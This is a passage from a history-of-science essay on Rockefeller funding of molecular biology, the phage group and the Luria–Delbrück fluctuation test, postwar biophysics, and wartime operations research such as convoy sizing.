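García Deister tested the argument on a discovery that many histories treat as foundational to the new field. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how a bacterium turns on the genes it needs to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. One gene makes a repressor, a molecule that attaches to the DNA and keeps a group of nearby genes switched off. When lactose is present, it binds to the repressor and disables it, which turns the genes on. Jacob and Monod called the group of genes an operon.

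García Deister argues that nobody had identified gene regulation as a problem before the work that led to the operon. This contradicts the usual story, in which the foundation funded research on the fundamental problems of life, gene regulation was one of them, and the operon was the solution. In the 1950s Jacob worked in the institute's attic on viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria. Monod, who moved to the ground floor in 1954, was studying how bacteria begin to make an enzyme when the substance it digests appears. Gene regulation became a problem that people could set out to solve only after the two men realised that both sets of results could be examples of the same thing. A plan that Pauling sent to the foundation in 1945, for fifteen years of research costing $6 million, did not include gene regulation among the "central problems of biology".

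The foundation mainly contributed equipment to the Paris work, especially in the mid-1950s, when Monod took over a department. Scientists travelling between France and the United States brought techniques with them, and Delbrück's circle in California helped develop the experimental systems that Jacob used. García Deister concludes that Abir-Am's criticism had larger consequences than Abir-Am noticed, because if the foundation was not central to the field, historians also have to give up the idea that molecular biology advanced by solving problems defined beforehand.

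One French discovery is limited evidence for that conclusion. Jacob and Monod did much of the work after the foundation's special programme had ended, and Pauling's plan was one applicant's view of what mattered. But the case fits Kohler's later account of Weaver as mainly concerned with helping people who worked across disciplines, rather than with solving particular problems. It also suggests that equipment and travel can help with questions that no patron or scientist has yet thought of.

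### How biology money helped to buy a physics machine

Scientists who want instruments will seek out a patron known for paying for them. *Niels Bohr as fund raiser* (Aaserud, 1985) describes how Bohr used two Rockefeller programmes, neither meant for physics research as such, to turn his Copenhagen institute towards studying the atomic nucleus.

Until 1934 Bohr's institute was best known for his long, informal discussions of quantum theory with young visitors. Weaver was eager to have such a famous name in his programme, and in 1932 he made the institute his first stop in Copenhagen, although nobody at the institute had ever done biological research. In July 1933 Bohr suggested that he might direct one to three young scientists in some quantitative biological problem. He was no more specific when two of the foundation's officers visited the following April. They wanted to support him, but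 they could not give him a project grant until he proposed a specific project.

By then the foundation was also helping scholars who had lost their posts in Nazi Germany. In January 1934 it agreed to pay for two eminent experimenters, James Franck and George Hevesy, to work with Bohr for three years. Soon afterwards, physicists in Paris and Rome learned to make ordinary elements radioactive by bombarding them with particles. Bohr saw that his new colleagues needed equipment and a research programme, and set them to work on the nucleus. Franck had no experience in nuclear physics and complained that others were publishing his results before he could write them up.

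The same discovery gave Bohr a biological project. In the 1920s Hevesy had used naturally radioactive elements to follow substances through plants and animals, but only a few such elements existed. High-voltage equipment could now produce radioactive forms of many more, including phosphorus, which living things use. In October 1934 Bohr proposed that Hevesy work on this with August Krogh, a Danish physiologist with a Nobel Prize. Franck and Hevesy had already discussed in letters buying such equipment for nuclear physics.

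Bohr told each patron what it was likely to want to hear. In January 1935 he asked the Carlsberg Foundation, a Danish charity, for a high-voltage laboratory, arguing that physicists' interest was shifting to the nucleus. He said that continued Rockefeller support depended on it, but did not mention that the Rockefeller money was for biology. Carlsberg agreed on condition that the running costs came from elsewhere, and Bohr cited this condition in his application to the Rockefeller Foundation. By then the proposal no longer named Krogh. When Hevesy delivered it to the foundation's Paris office, he assured the officer that it was "in no wise an attempt" to get equipment for competing in pure physics.

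Some of the foundation's officers suspected that the plan contained too little biology, but in April 1935 they approved money for a cyclotron, assistants, equipment and five years of running costs. The cyclotron, the first working one in Europe, started up in November 1938, and physicists were soon using it to study nuclear fission. Most of the institute's papers had been about the atomic nucleus since 1936.

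The foundation did get biological research for its money. By 1937 Hevesy was spending all his time tracing elements through living things, and he quickly became the world's leading expert on it. Aaserud therefore does not think Bohr's appeals for biological research were just a tactic. But Hevesy's small group had little to do with the physicists, although they shared machines. Bohr could leave the biology to Hevesy while everyone else carried on with physics, so the grant had little effect on what the physicists studied.

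In 1936 Weaver named Bohr, Krogh and Hevesy among the best evidence that his programme had changed the direction of research. That is partly fair for Hevesy, although he had tried similar experiments a decade earlier and the discovery of artificial radioactivity would have tempted him back to them anyway. Bohr's physicists, however, moved into nuclear physics. Simon Flexner had warned in 1934 that large grants would draw scientists away from their real interests, but Bohr kept to his, and the foundation's money supported work its officers had not intended to fund.

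### A mathematician's theory of proteins

Weaver's 1936 list also included Linus Pauling and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch. Wrinch was the kind of recruit the programme wanted. In 1934 she published a paper in *Nature* that tried to explain the behaviour of chromosomes by patterns in their proteins. A year later, according to Agnes Scott College's biography, the foundation gave her a five-year fellowship to apply mathematics to biological problems.

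Chemists knew that proteins contained long chains of amino acids, but not how those chains folded into compact molecules. A paper from the 1930s that Rzepa quotes proposed treating this as a problem in geometry, by working out every possible type of folding and then testing each against the facts. At the time, there were two candidates for what held the folds in place. One was hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions between parts of the molecule. The other was Wrinch's "cyclol" link, a much rarer chemical bond that would join neighbouring stretches of chain into hexagonal rings and so turn the chain into a flat sheet.

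On 6 March 1937 Pauling gave Weaver his opinion of Wrinch's theory. He thought her "a very clever person" and had some sympathy for her approach, but he believed the hexagonal rings were wrong, because experiments had persuaded him and Alfred Mirsky that hydrogen bonds determined the structure of natural proteins. He also complained that she offered several alternatives and no definite predictions. Her work reminded him of theories of crystal structure from about fifteen years earlier, whose inventors had relied on the consistency of their systems instead of testing them. Those structures had been beautifully symmetrical but wrong, and he thought Wrinch depended too much on the assumption that "nicely symmetrical structures are the right ones".

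Pauling had a rival theory and was one of Weaver's grantees, so he was not a neutral referee. But he did not advise Weaver to drop Wrinch. He thought her ideas might eventually help solve the problem, and he hoped she would visit him to discuss them.

Later in 1937 Wrinch proposed that whole protein molecules were cyclol sheets folded into closed cages. Geometry allowed only cages of certain sizes, and one of them contained exactly 288 amino acids, which coincidentally matched a number some chemists had proposed for common proteins. In 1939 Pauling and the chemist Carl Niemann argued that a cyclol sheet would contain so much more energy than an ordinary chain that proteins were very unlikely to be made that way. In the late 1950s researchers worked out the structures of myoglobin and haemoglobin, two proteins that carry oxygen, and found folded chains and no cyclol cages.

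If Pauling's diagnosis was right, Wrinch brought a mathematician's taste for symmetry into a subject where it was a poor guide, a small example of a recruit's habits distorting a research agenda. The harm was probably limited, because the theory was precise enough for chemists to refute and the fellowship was a modest investment. But Weaver, also a mathematician, had listed Wrinch's work as a success ten months before Pauling sent his criticisms, so Weaver evidently could not yet tell which of the two was on the right track. Pauling's 1954 Nobel Prize helps the foundation's reputation, but nobody counts the fellowships that led to theories like Wrinch's.

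### Proteins, genes and social control

Wrinch and Pauling disagreed about how proteins folded, but both assumed that proteins were the molecules to study. In *The Molecular Vision of Life*, Kay (1993) sees a wider distortion in the programme's preference for proteins and in the hopes of social control that she believes lay behind it. She examines how private centres of power shaped the scientific agenda, and argues that the American architects of molecular biology laid the groundwork for genetic engineering and the human genome projects.

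The foundation did favour proteins. Weaver believed that they entered into almost every process of life, and protein research was central to the plan that Pauling sent him in 1945, which Beadle also signed. Genes turned out to be made of DNA, but it is hard to blame the foundation for the mistake. According to Olby's history, most scientists who thought about the question assumed until the late 1940s that genes were proteins. They thought nucleic acids (DNA and its relative RNA) only played a supporting role, and they explained away conflicting results. For instance, when ultraviolet light that DNA absorbs caused mutations, two radiation researchers suggested that the DNA might merely pass the energy on to the protein beside it. Rockefeller money may have prolonged this consensus but did not create it. The programme did not exclude nucleic acids either. Astbury's laboratory, which it funded,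 took the first X-ray photographs of them.

The first strong evidence that genes were made of DNA came in 1944, when Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that DNA could carry a heritable trait from one strain of bacteria to another. They worked at the Rockefeller Institute, which Flexner had run on the principle that scientists should follow their own interests. Rockefeller money funded both Weaver's planned programme and the institute, and this result came from the institute. One discovery cannot settle the argument over planning, but this is the kind Flexner thought a plan might miss.

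There is also evidence for Kay's claim about social control. Kohler reports that in the mid-1920s Edwin Embree, another Rockefeller officer, organised a programme in "human biology" that covered human genetics and racial biology. The programme gave Raymond Pearl a large grant for work that included research on "racial hybrids". When Weaver appealed to the trustees in 1934 and spoke of breeding "superior men", he also asked whether science could "rationalize human behavior".

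It is less clear whether such hopes determined which experiments the foundation funded. Kohler's study, published seventeen years before Kay's book, gives several reasons for doubt. Embree's programme did not survive the 1928 reorganisation. Weaver's talk of human behaviour had helped to protect his programme during the Depression, but by 1935 he was moving away from that theme, and he was rather relieved to lose sex research and hormones in 1937. García Deister's history of the operon is also a difficulty for Kay, who counted gene regulation among the fundamental problems the foundation had set out to solve.

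The eugenic appeal may still have influenced some of the trustees. But Weaver spent much more on joining biology to chemistry than on anything resembling the control of human behaviour, which he talked about less and less after the crisis of 1934.

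## The phage group and the postwar boom in biophysics

Most of Weaver's physicists lent biologists a machine or a method and kept their posts in physics, but Max Delbrück moved into biology and then helped to bring in others. From 1940 he and Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor, gathered a loose circle of scientists who studied bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. Historians call this circle the phage group. After 1945 many other physicists began to study living things under the name of biophysics, a subject that Weaver had declined to build up before the war.

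### Delbrück's route into biology

Delbrück trained in theoretical physics at Göttingen. In 1931 a Rockefeller fellowship took him to Copenhagen, to work in Niels Bohr's circle, and then to Zurich. The next year he heard Bohr suggest in a lecture, "Light and Life", that ideas from quantum mechanics might apply to biology. Delbrück came to hope that biologists would find a paradox as deep as the one physicists had found in light, which behaves as both a wave and a particle, and would need new principles to resolve it.

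That autumn Delbrück went to Berlin as theoretical adviser to the physicist Lise Meitner. He later said he had wanted to be near the city's biology institutes, but he did not fully trust this explanation. In a 1978 interview, he admitted that he remembered only what he had said about the decision afterwards. He might also have feared he was not good enough for the alternative, a job with Wolfgang Pauli in Zurich.

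After the Nazis took power, Delbrück and a few other physicists held a private seminar, mostly at his mother's house, and invited biologists to it. One result was a 1935 paper by Delbrück, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky and the radiation specialist K. G. Zimmer, which used the effects of radiation on fruit flies to argue that genes were stable large molecules. Delbrück recalled in *How It Was* that "absolutely nobody" read the Göttingen journal it came out in, but Timofeeff-Ressovsky seems to have posted copies to the leading geneticists.

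Delbrück's second Rockefeller fellowship, in 1937, came about almost by accident. An officer from the foundation's Paris office was checking up on former fellows, found him reading a book on population genetics, and suggested that he study in London. Delbrück said he preferred the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory studied fruit fly genetics, and the officer agreed at once. By then Delbrück had attended two Nazi indoctrination camps for would-be lecturers without satisfying the organisers, and he could see that a German university career was unlikely. The fellowship made his move possible, but Bohr's influence and Nazi rule had already given him his reasons for it.

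Delbrück made little headway with the literature on fruit fly genetics, which had its own vocabulary and in which "every genotype was about a mile long". Then he met Emory Ellis, a Caltech researcher who had isolated a phage from a litre of Los Angeles sewage. Ellis spread bacteria over a plate so that they grew into an even lawn, and added the phage. By the next morning each virus particle had produced a hole about a millimetre wide, so anyone could count viruses by eye. Delbrück thought this was as close as he would get to experiments on "something like atoms in biology", and he gave up flies to join Ellis. After a year Ellis had to go back to studying tumours in mice, apparently because his fellowship was for cancer research, while Delbrück's evidently had no such condition.

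The foundation helped Delbrück again when his fellowship ran out, just after war began in Europe. Morgan offered him no post, and he lived for several months on money borrowed from friends. The foundation pointed him to a job in the physics department at Vanderbilt University, in Nashville, and paid half of the $2,500 salary in return for an informal promise that he would have half his time for research. This cost less than a fifth of Weaver's usual project grant. The subsidy probably did as much to keep Delbrück in biology as the fellowship had done to bring him there, because without it he might have spent the war teaching physics full time.

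### The 1943 experiment

Luria had read the 1935 paper in Rome, where he was specialising in radiology and learning some physics in Enrico Fermi's circle. According to *Luria Delbrück jackpots and epiphanies* in Genes to Genomes, he won a fellowship in 1938 and hoped to use it to work with Delbrück, but lost it under Mussolini's race laws. He went to Paris, fled on a bicycle as the German army approached, and reached New York in 1940. He met Delbrück that December.

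Their most famous joint paper, *Mutations of bacteria from virus sensitivity to virus resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943), shows what a physicist's training could add to such work. It addressed an old question about how bacteria become resistant to a virus. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears as they die, but it often clouds over again some hours later as a resistant variety grows. Some biologists believed that the virus induced resistance in a few bacteria, while others thought that a few had mutated before they were exposed to it. Nobody could settle the matter directly, because the only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the virus.

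Luria first tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, as the mutation theory implied. The results varied widely from day to day. Then, at a dance, he watched a colleague lose repeatedly at a slot machine before hitting the jackpot. He realised that the variation might be evidence for the theory.

If the virus induces resistance, each of the N bacteria in a culture has the same small chance p of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives. The number of survivors has a mean of Np and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of Np(1 − p). Because p is tiny, the mean and variance are almost equal.

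If bacteria mutate at random while the culture grows, each has a chance a of mutating in each generation. The culture holds N/2ᵏ bacteria k generations before the virus arrives, so on average aN/2ᵏ of them mutate then, and each mutant leaves 2ᵏ resistant descendants by the time the virus arrives. Every generation therefore adds the same amount, aN, to the mean number of resistant bacteria.

The number of mutations in that generation has a variance equal to its mean, aN/2ᵏ. Each mutation counts 2ᵏ times, which multiplies the variance by the square of 2ᵏ, so the generation adds aN × 2ᵏ to the total variance. The earliest generations therefore contribute the most. Over g generations, the mean is gaN and the variance is aN(2ᵍ − 1), so the variance is (2ᵍ − 1)/g times the mean, or about 100 times the mean after ten generations.

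Luria and Delbrück did the equivalent calculation for continuous growth. They also took into account that very early mutations are so rare that a set of twenty cultures may well contain none. This lowers the variance an experimenter should expect, but it is still far above the mean.

In one test, Luria grew twenty small cultures separately and spread a sample of each on a plate covered with virus. To check the method, he also took ten samples from a single culture. These samples should differ only by chance under either theory, because mixing spreads any family of mutants evenly through the liquid.

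| | Ten samples from one culture | One sample from each of 20 cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest and most resistant colonies | 13 and 26 | 0 and 107 |
| Mean | 16.7 | 11.35 |
| Variance | 15 | 694 |
| Prediction if the virus induces resistance | Variance about equal to mean | Variance about equal to mean |
| Prediction if bacteria mutate beforehand | Variance about equal to mean | Variance far above mean |

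Eleven of the twenty separate cultures produced no resistant colonies, while two, with 107 and 64, produced about three-quarters of the total. The variance was about 60 times the mean, which the theory of induced resistance could not explain.

The mutation theory fitted the data only roughly. It predicted a standard deviation of 0.94 times the mean for this set of cultures, but the actual figure was 2.3 times the mean. Luria and Delbrück found the same kind of excess in almost every experiment. They suggested that an exceptionally early mutation accounted for some of it, and that bacteria might also mutate more often when growing fast, which would favour early mutations and large families.

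The method also let biologists measure how often bacteria mutate. In another experiment, Luria tested 87 whole cultures and found no resistant bacteria in 29 of them. If mutations happen at random, the share of cultures with no mutations is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number per culture. Here that share was one-third, so m was about 1.1. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, so there was roughly one mutation for every 220 million bacteria.

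A footnote to the paper lists the division of work as "Theory by M. D., experiments by S. E. L." Luria, the doctor, had the central idea, so the case does not show that a physicist was needed to think of it. Delbrück worked out exactly what each theory predicted. He wrote to Luria in January 1943 that the problem needed a written theory and that he had started on one, according to Memorial University's *Origins of Molecular Biology*. He needed little knowledge of bacteria for this, because Luria had already turned the biological question into one about probability.

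### Shared strains and a summer course

Until 1944 most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated for themselves, so they could not easily combine their results. Delbrück persuaded them to accept a "phage treaty", as the National Academies Press's *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* recounts. They would concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, and on one strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which all seven infect. Luria, Hershey and colleagues also drew up an outline of working terms for the new field. (Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St Louis, had joined the other two in the early 1940s.)

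The treaty unified the subject but also narrowed it. The seven phages multiply inside a bacterium and burst it, so they were poorly suited to studying viruses that lie dormant in their hosts. André Lwoff, of the Pasteur Institute, met the group in 1946 and was enthusiastic, but he began work on dormant viruses only in about 1949, according to the National Academies Press memoir. François Jacob's half of the work on the operon later grew out of that subject. The treaty mildly distorted the group's research agenda, but the scientists had imposed it on themselves, and it gave them results that everyone could check.

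Luria also thought that phage research would never become important unless more people took it up, and he seems to have been the one who pushed for a course. The group had spent its summers since 1941 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island whose director, Milislav Demerec, had himself switched from fruit flies to bacteria and phages. Delbrück taught the first course there in 1945. He was the main instructor for three years, and the course ran every summer for 26 years.

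Students learned the group's standard methods at the bench and learned to treat biology as a quantitative subject. Applicants for the first course had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and the properties of exponential functions. This must have reassured physicists, who already knew the material. Delbrück remembered the first class as "marvelously motley". Over the years, students ranged from recent PhDs to Leo Szilard, an eminent nuclear physicist who came in 1947. Szilard brought Aaron Novick, a younger colleague from the atomic bomb project who had agreed immediately when Szilard proposed that they go into biology together.

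More than 400 people took the course. Of the roughly 130 who attended in the first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. The National Academies Press memoir treats this as a sign of the course's value for recruitment, but concedes that the course may only have confirmed an interest these people already had. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968), which was not a neutral judge of its own summer courses, went further, reporting that many distinguished investigators had taken them before their famous discoveries and had often learned there "what was important to do".

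Delbrück made the more modest and more believable claim that only a few students became phage workers, but many others could now read the phage literature with understanding. In a few weeks, the course taught people enough to judge a newcomer's work. The hundred or so early students who went back to other subjects were therefore not a failure of recruitment.

The group kept its members in contact after they had left. *Delbrück*, in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, describes how he would take colleagues to the institute's marine laboratory, lock them up with pencils and paper and order them to write. They criticised one another's drafts, and after three days each had a finished paper. A conference in 1950 brought together people who worked on animal, plant and bacterial viruses. *Viruses 1950* (1950) explains that each participant had to write an intelligible account of one specialty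 and study everybody else's.

Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, used the phage group as a case study of how a research field forms. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, sociologists who treat fields as networks of people usually describe four stages, which begin with a rather vague grouping and move on to a network of researchers who communicate with one another. The phage group's early history fits that pattern. In 1940 Delbrück and Luria were probably the only two people interested in phages as a route to the gene. Eight people came to the first phage meeting, in Nashville in 1947, and hundreds came to the later ones.

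The wider subject grew too. In June 1953, 272 scientists attended a Cold Spring Harbor symposium on viruses (Cobb, 2013). Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1969) estimated that slightly over 2,500 people worldwide were doing sensible work in molecular biology. These figures cover different populations, so they can't be used to trace the phage group's growth. A sequence of stages also describes growth without explaining it, because a field that later died out could have passed through the same first two stages.

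### How much Schrödinger's book mattered

Many accounts partly credit Erwin Schrödinger's short book *What Is Life?* (1944) with recruiting physicists. Schrödinger, a quantum physicist, discussed how physics could help explain living things and emphasized Delbrück's model of mutation from the 1935 paper. Why Evolution Is True's *Happy birthday Max Delbrück* (2016) claims that the book "entranced a generation of scientists", many of them physicists, and names James Watson, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins in that connection. The Caltech profile is more restrained, reporting that most biologists took little notice but that several excellent physicists read the book soon after the war and later moved into phage research.

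Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* could not have played a larger role in founding the phage group, because Delbrück, Luria and Hershey were all working on phages before it appeared. The phage treaty dates from the same year as the book. Of the book's three famous readers, Crick and Wilkins were physicists but did their best-known work outside the group, while Watson was a biologist and Luria's first graduate student.

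The testimony also suffers from survivorship bias, since nobody asks the physicists who enjoyed *What Is Life?* and stayed in physics. The memories may also be unreliable, as Delbrück suspected of his own memory of choosing Berlin. The book probably did interest some physicists in the gene, but it didn't give them an experiment to do, as the course did from 1945.

Delbrück came to biology hoping to find a paradox like that of the wave and the particle, but biologists found none, and ordinary chemistry was enough to explain heredity. A wrong idea about what researchers will discover in a field can evidently still attract good people to it, provided they are willing to drop the idea when experiments contradict it.

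### The biophysics boom

The phage group was small and cost little. The boom in biophysics after 1945 drew on physicists' new prestige and the money that came with it. Rasmussen (1997) linked the boom to Hiroshima in the subtitle of *The Midcentury Biophysics Bubble*.

In 1949, 96% of the money for basic physics research in American universities came from defence-related federal agencies, according to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare. These agencies included the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the bomb project's laboratories and reactors. The figure covers physics in general, and biophysicists also had private funders, including the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which set up a Biophysics Section in its Department of Terrestrial Magnetism in 1946.

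Despite its name, the department had been a leading centre for nuclear physics since the 1930s. Biologists had been asking to use its machines for years, and by 1939 they took up about half the time on its newest particle accelerator. After the war the physicist Philip Abelson became chairman of the new section, with Richard Roberts and Dean Cowie as its first members. According to Carnegie Science, the subject changed for two reasons. Many nuclear physicists felt uneasy about the bomb and liked the idea of using their techniques for peaceful ends, and radioactive tracers had made it possible to answer questions that biologists previously couldn't approach. Abelson hoped that physicists, with their habit of separating variables and skill at building instruments, "might be able to crack some of the complex puzzles" of living matter.

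The three had to learn biology as beginners. Roberts took the phage course in the summer of 1947 and came back enthusiastic about bacteria and viruses, while Abelson spent the same summer among conventional biologists at Woods Hole, a marine laboratory in Massachusetts. The group did not hire a biologist until about 1951, but its employer paid the members to learn, an advantage few recruits to a new field get.

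After Roberts's visit to Cold Spring Harbor, the group settled on *E. coli* and studied how the bacterium builds its own substance from simple chemicals. They fed it compounds containing radioactive carbon, phosphorus or sulphur, let it divide several times, crushed the cells, and separated the molecules by letting a liquid carry them different distances along a sheet of paper. Photographic film laid over the paper darkened wherever there were radioactive molecules. The group used this method to trace how *E. coli* makes 15 of the 19 amino acids found in it. Their 1955 book became a standard reference for molecular biologists, and the section eventually published about 200 papers.

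### Government isotopes

Before the war, a biologist who wanted radioactive material usually had to know a physicist with a cyclotron. The reactors built for the bomb could make far more of it. The bomb project's managers staged the first shipment on 2 August 1946, in front of the reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with dozens of newspaper reporters watching. By 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission had sent nearly 64,000 shipments to scientists and doctors, according to *Life Atomic* (Creager, 2013).

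The Commission had political reasons to favour biology. Creager (2009) explains in *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* that the public associated nuclear physics with weapons and regarded medicine and biology as peaceful, so officials gave those subjects priority when they exported isotopes. For the first year they exported none. Britain's atomic laboratory asked for a small amount of radioactive phosphorus-32 for biological research in the spring of 1946, and people in twenty countries had made requests by March 1947, but the first foreign shipments arrived only that autumn. American laboratories got isotopes more easily, though at first they had to build them into useful compounds themselves. In October 1948 Physics Today's *AEC News* (1948) reported that the Commission would begin to supply some of these compounds ready-made.

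Once phosphorus-32 was plentiful, phage researchers used it to label phages and see how much of the parent's material reached its offspring. Creager's *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group* finds that the first studies of this kind failed to show how inheritance worked, but led unexpectedly to a new type of experiment. In *The mortality of bacteriophage containing assimilated radioactive phosphorus*, Hershey, Kamen and colleagues (1951) found that phages containing the isotope died off in proportion to how radioactive their phosphorus was. About one in twelve decays of a phosphorus atom killed the phage that contained it, while the radiation given off had almost no effect. These "suicide experiments" preoccupied the field in the mid-1950s.

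Isotopes may also have drawn researchers' attention to DNA. DNA contains a lot of phosphorus and most proteins contain very little, so phosphorus-32 labels DNA and leaves most protein unlabelled. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the DNA of phages with radioactive phosphorus and their protein with radioactive sulphur. The Genes to Genomes account credits this experiment with showing that phages' hereditary material is DNA. The Atomic Energy Commission had no theory of life comparable to Weaver's belief in proteins, but the isotopes it distributed made some questions much easier to study than others.

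### Did the small group outlast the boom?

The dates do not neatly fit a story in which the small phage group lasted because of its habits while the large biophysics boom collapsed. The phage course ran from 1945 to 1970, and Carnegie's Biophysics Section ran from 1946 to 1974. The annual phage meetings continued until at least 1981, but historians disagree about whether biophysics collapsed at all. Rasmussen wrote of a bubble, while *The postwar fortunes of biophysics* (de Chadarevian, 2023) describes a field that "flourished" in the decades after the war.

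The two endings also had similar causes, since in each case a larger field had absorbed what the specialists knew. Abelson, by then president of the Carnegie Institution, decided with its trustees that the section no longer held a unique position, because molecular biologists everywhere had adopted the methods it had pioneered. In 1968, Cold Spring Harbor's managers were wondering whether their summer courses were still worthwhile. The laboratory went on teaching the subject through courses in bacterial genetics. Maloy treats these as successors to Delbrück's in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*.

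The phage group has the more famous record, including the Nobel Prize that Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared in 1969. But a comparison with one Carnegie section cannot explain why. Both groups were small, chose *E. coli* and relied on the same kind of radioactive tracers, and the Carnegie physicists learned about the bacterium on the phage group's course. A fair test would need the records of many postwar biophysics groups, including those that closed after a few years.

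Delbrück's later career offers a better comparison. In the early 1950s, when he thought phage was "in good hands", he took up *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light, to study how living things sense their surroundings. He again used one simple organism, a small group of collaborators and a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. By 1969 the phage meetings were attracting hundreds of people, while the *Phycomyces* group was still small. Since the leader, the place and most of the method were the same, the difference probably had a good deal to do with the problem. Phages let people study heredity in something they could count by eye, and their tools turned out to be good enough to find the answer. Delbrück also faced more competition for recruits the second time, since by the 1960s able young physicists who wanted to enter biology had many other laboratories to choose from.

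## Operations research: wartime scientists, then mathematicians

The first scientists in operations research joined to help win a war, and few can have expected to stay, so they were not deterred by the lack of secure jobs that had kept young physicists out of biophysics in the 1930s. Between 1938 and 1945, British and American forces brought in physicists, biologists and mathematicians to study how to make better use of the weapons and ships they already had. Most returned to their own subjects afterwards. The US Navy then paid pure mathematicians to work on the theory of planning, and operations research became much more mathematical than it had been during the war.

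### Who joined during the war

British operations research began with radar. An air-defence exercise in July 1938 confirmed that radar could detect aircraft, but the system still fell far short of what the air force needed. A. P. Rowe, who ran the radar research station at Bawdsey, therefore proposed research into how people used the equipment (Kjeldsen 2003, *New Mathematical Disciplines and Research in the Wake of World War II*). By the summer of 1941, the Royal Air Force (RAF) valued such work enough to set up groups for it across its units.

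The best-known leader of these groups was Patrick Blackett, an experimental physicist who had fought at the Battle of Jutland in the First World War. According to *The Origins of OR*, a guide from INFORMS, the field's American professional society, Blackett set up a group in the army's Anti-Aircraft Command and later formed others at RAF Coastal Command and the Admiralty. Most of the available physicists were already working on radar, so the anti-aircraft group drew mainly on biologists and physiologists, carefully selected from universities around the country.

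The shortage of physicists probably did little harm, because much of the work was gathering data and doing basic statistics. Cecil Gordon, a geneticist, studied how the RAF scheduled aircraft maintenance and found a way to get many more flying hours a month from the same number of mechanics. The National Research Council's *Operations Research with special reference to nonmilitary research* (1951) pointed out that none of this involved any principle of genetics. The council had a reason to stress how well scientific training transfers, since it was trying to interest physicists and executives in the field, but Gordon's case supports the claim. The useful parts of the training were probability, statistics and the habit of looking for the few variables that mattered.

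The Americans started later, partly because of how Vannevar Bush had organised wartime science. Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which gave civilian scientists contracts to design weapons in universities and companies. He wanted to shield research institutions from government control. Operations research broke down this separation by putting scientists beside the officers who used the weapons. Bush therefore resisted it and left the armed forces to recruit their own people, which they found difficult.

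The US Navy went ahead anyway and set up an antisubmarine group through a contract with Columbia University. Philip Morse, a physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the group, and about half of its members were mathematicians. Bush's own section heads began to oppose him on the issue, and in October 1943 he gave in and created an office to send scientists into the field.

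### Access to commanders and data

In September 1941 Blackett told senior Admiralty staff that scientists could help them "avoid running the war by gusts of emotion". *Scientists at the Operational Level*, his notes for the talk, won him the post of chief adviser on operational research that December, according to the Royal Society's catalogue. He now worked at headquarters, where he could see the records and speak to the people who gave orders. The RAF's groups were similarly placed within its Commands, and the RAF's own history of the subject attributes many of their results to teamwork between scientists and staff officers.

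Access mattered because officers often did not know which questions to ask. Blackett observed that the research groups had found most of the vital problems themselves. McCue, reviewing *Blackett's War*, Stephen Budiansky's book about the campaign against German submarines, writes that this was true on both sides of the Atlantic and gives depth-charge settings as an example. British aircraft dropped charges set to explode 100 to 150 feet down, the depth planners estimated a U-boat could reach in the 50 seconds or so before the aircraft arrived. These attacks damaged few U-boats. E. J. Williams, a physicist working with Blackett, realised that a boat with that much warning would also have moved sideways and was hardly worth attacking. He recommended shallower settings and a tighter pattern to catch boats that had been slow to dive. The National Research Council reported that these changes made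 air attacks on submarines five times as effective.

Good analysis could easily come to nothing if the analyst had no access to decision-makers. In the First World War, a British naval reserve officer named Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life, analysed mathematically how to defend ships in convoy. The Admiralty printed his conclusions early in 1918 but ignored them. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* recounts how its author found them in the Admiralty's vaults after the Second World War.

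Even Blackett did not always get his way. He and Williams wanted more heavy bombers to hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, but Air Marshal John Slessor opposed them and later wrote that scientists "must stick to their lasts" and that nobody could forecast a battle by "doing sums". Bombers had many other uses, and the decision involved rivalries between services and allies that no statistical study could resolve. According to McCue, the outcome was close to the right answer only because the Americans insisted on how the forces should use American-built aircraft.

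### The convoy problem

Blackett's first task at sea was to measure how well warships and aircraft protected convoys. He noticed that convoys lost about the same number of ships whatever their size. If so, each ship was safer in a large convoy, but the Royal Navy's doctrine favoured small ones. Before recommending large convoys, he asked himself which size he would choose if his children had to cross the Atlantic. The Admiralty accepted his advice, and convoy losses fell sharply.

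American records show the same pattern. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a US Navy study, examined 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column below is an estimate, calculated by dividing the losses by the midpoint of each size range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average number of escorts | Average number of ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share of ships sunk |
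|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.6% |
| 30 to 49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50 to 69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

Another analyst later explained Blackett's finding geometrically. If a convoy is a circle of radius r and each of its N ships needs an area a of sea, then πr² = Na, and the perimeter that the escorts must guard is 2πr = 2√(πaN). The perimeter grows with the square root of the number of ships, so doubling the ships makes it only about 41% longer.

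If two convoys with six escorts each combine, the twelve escorts guard a perimeter 1.41 times as long as each convoy had before. Each escort then watches about 71% of its former stretch, so a U-boat has a harder time slipping through. Combining four convoys halves the stretch per escort.

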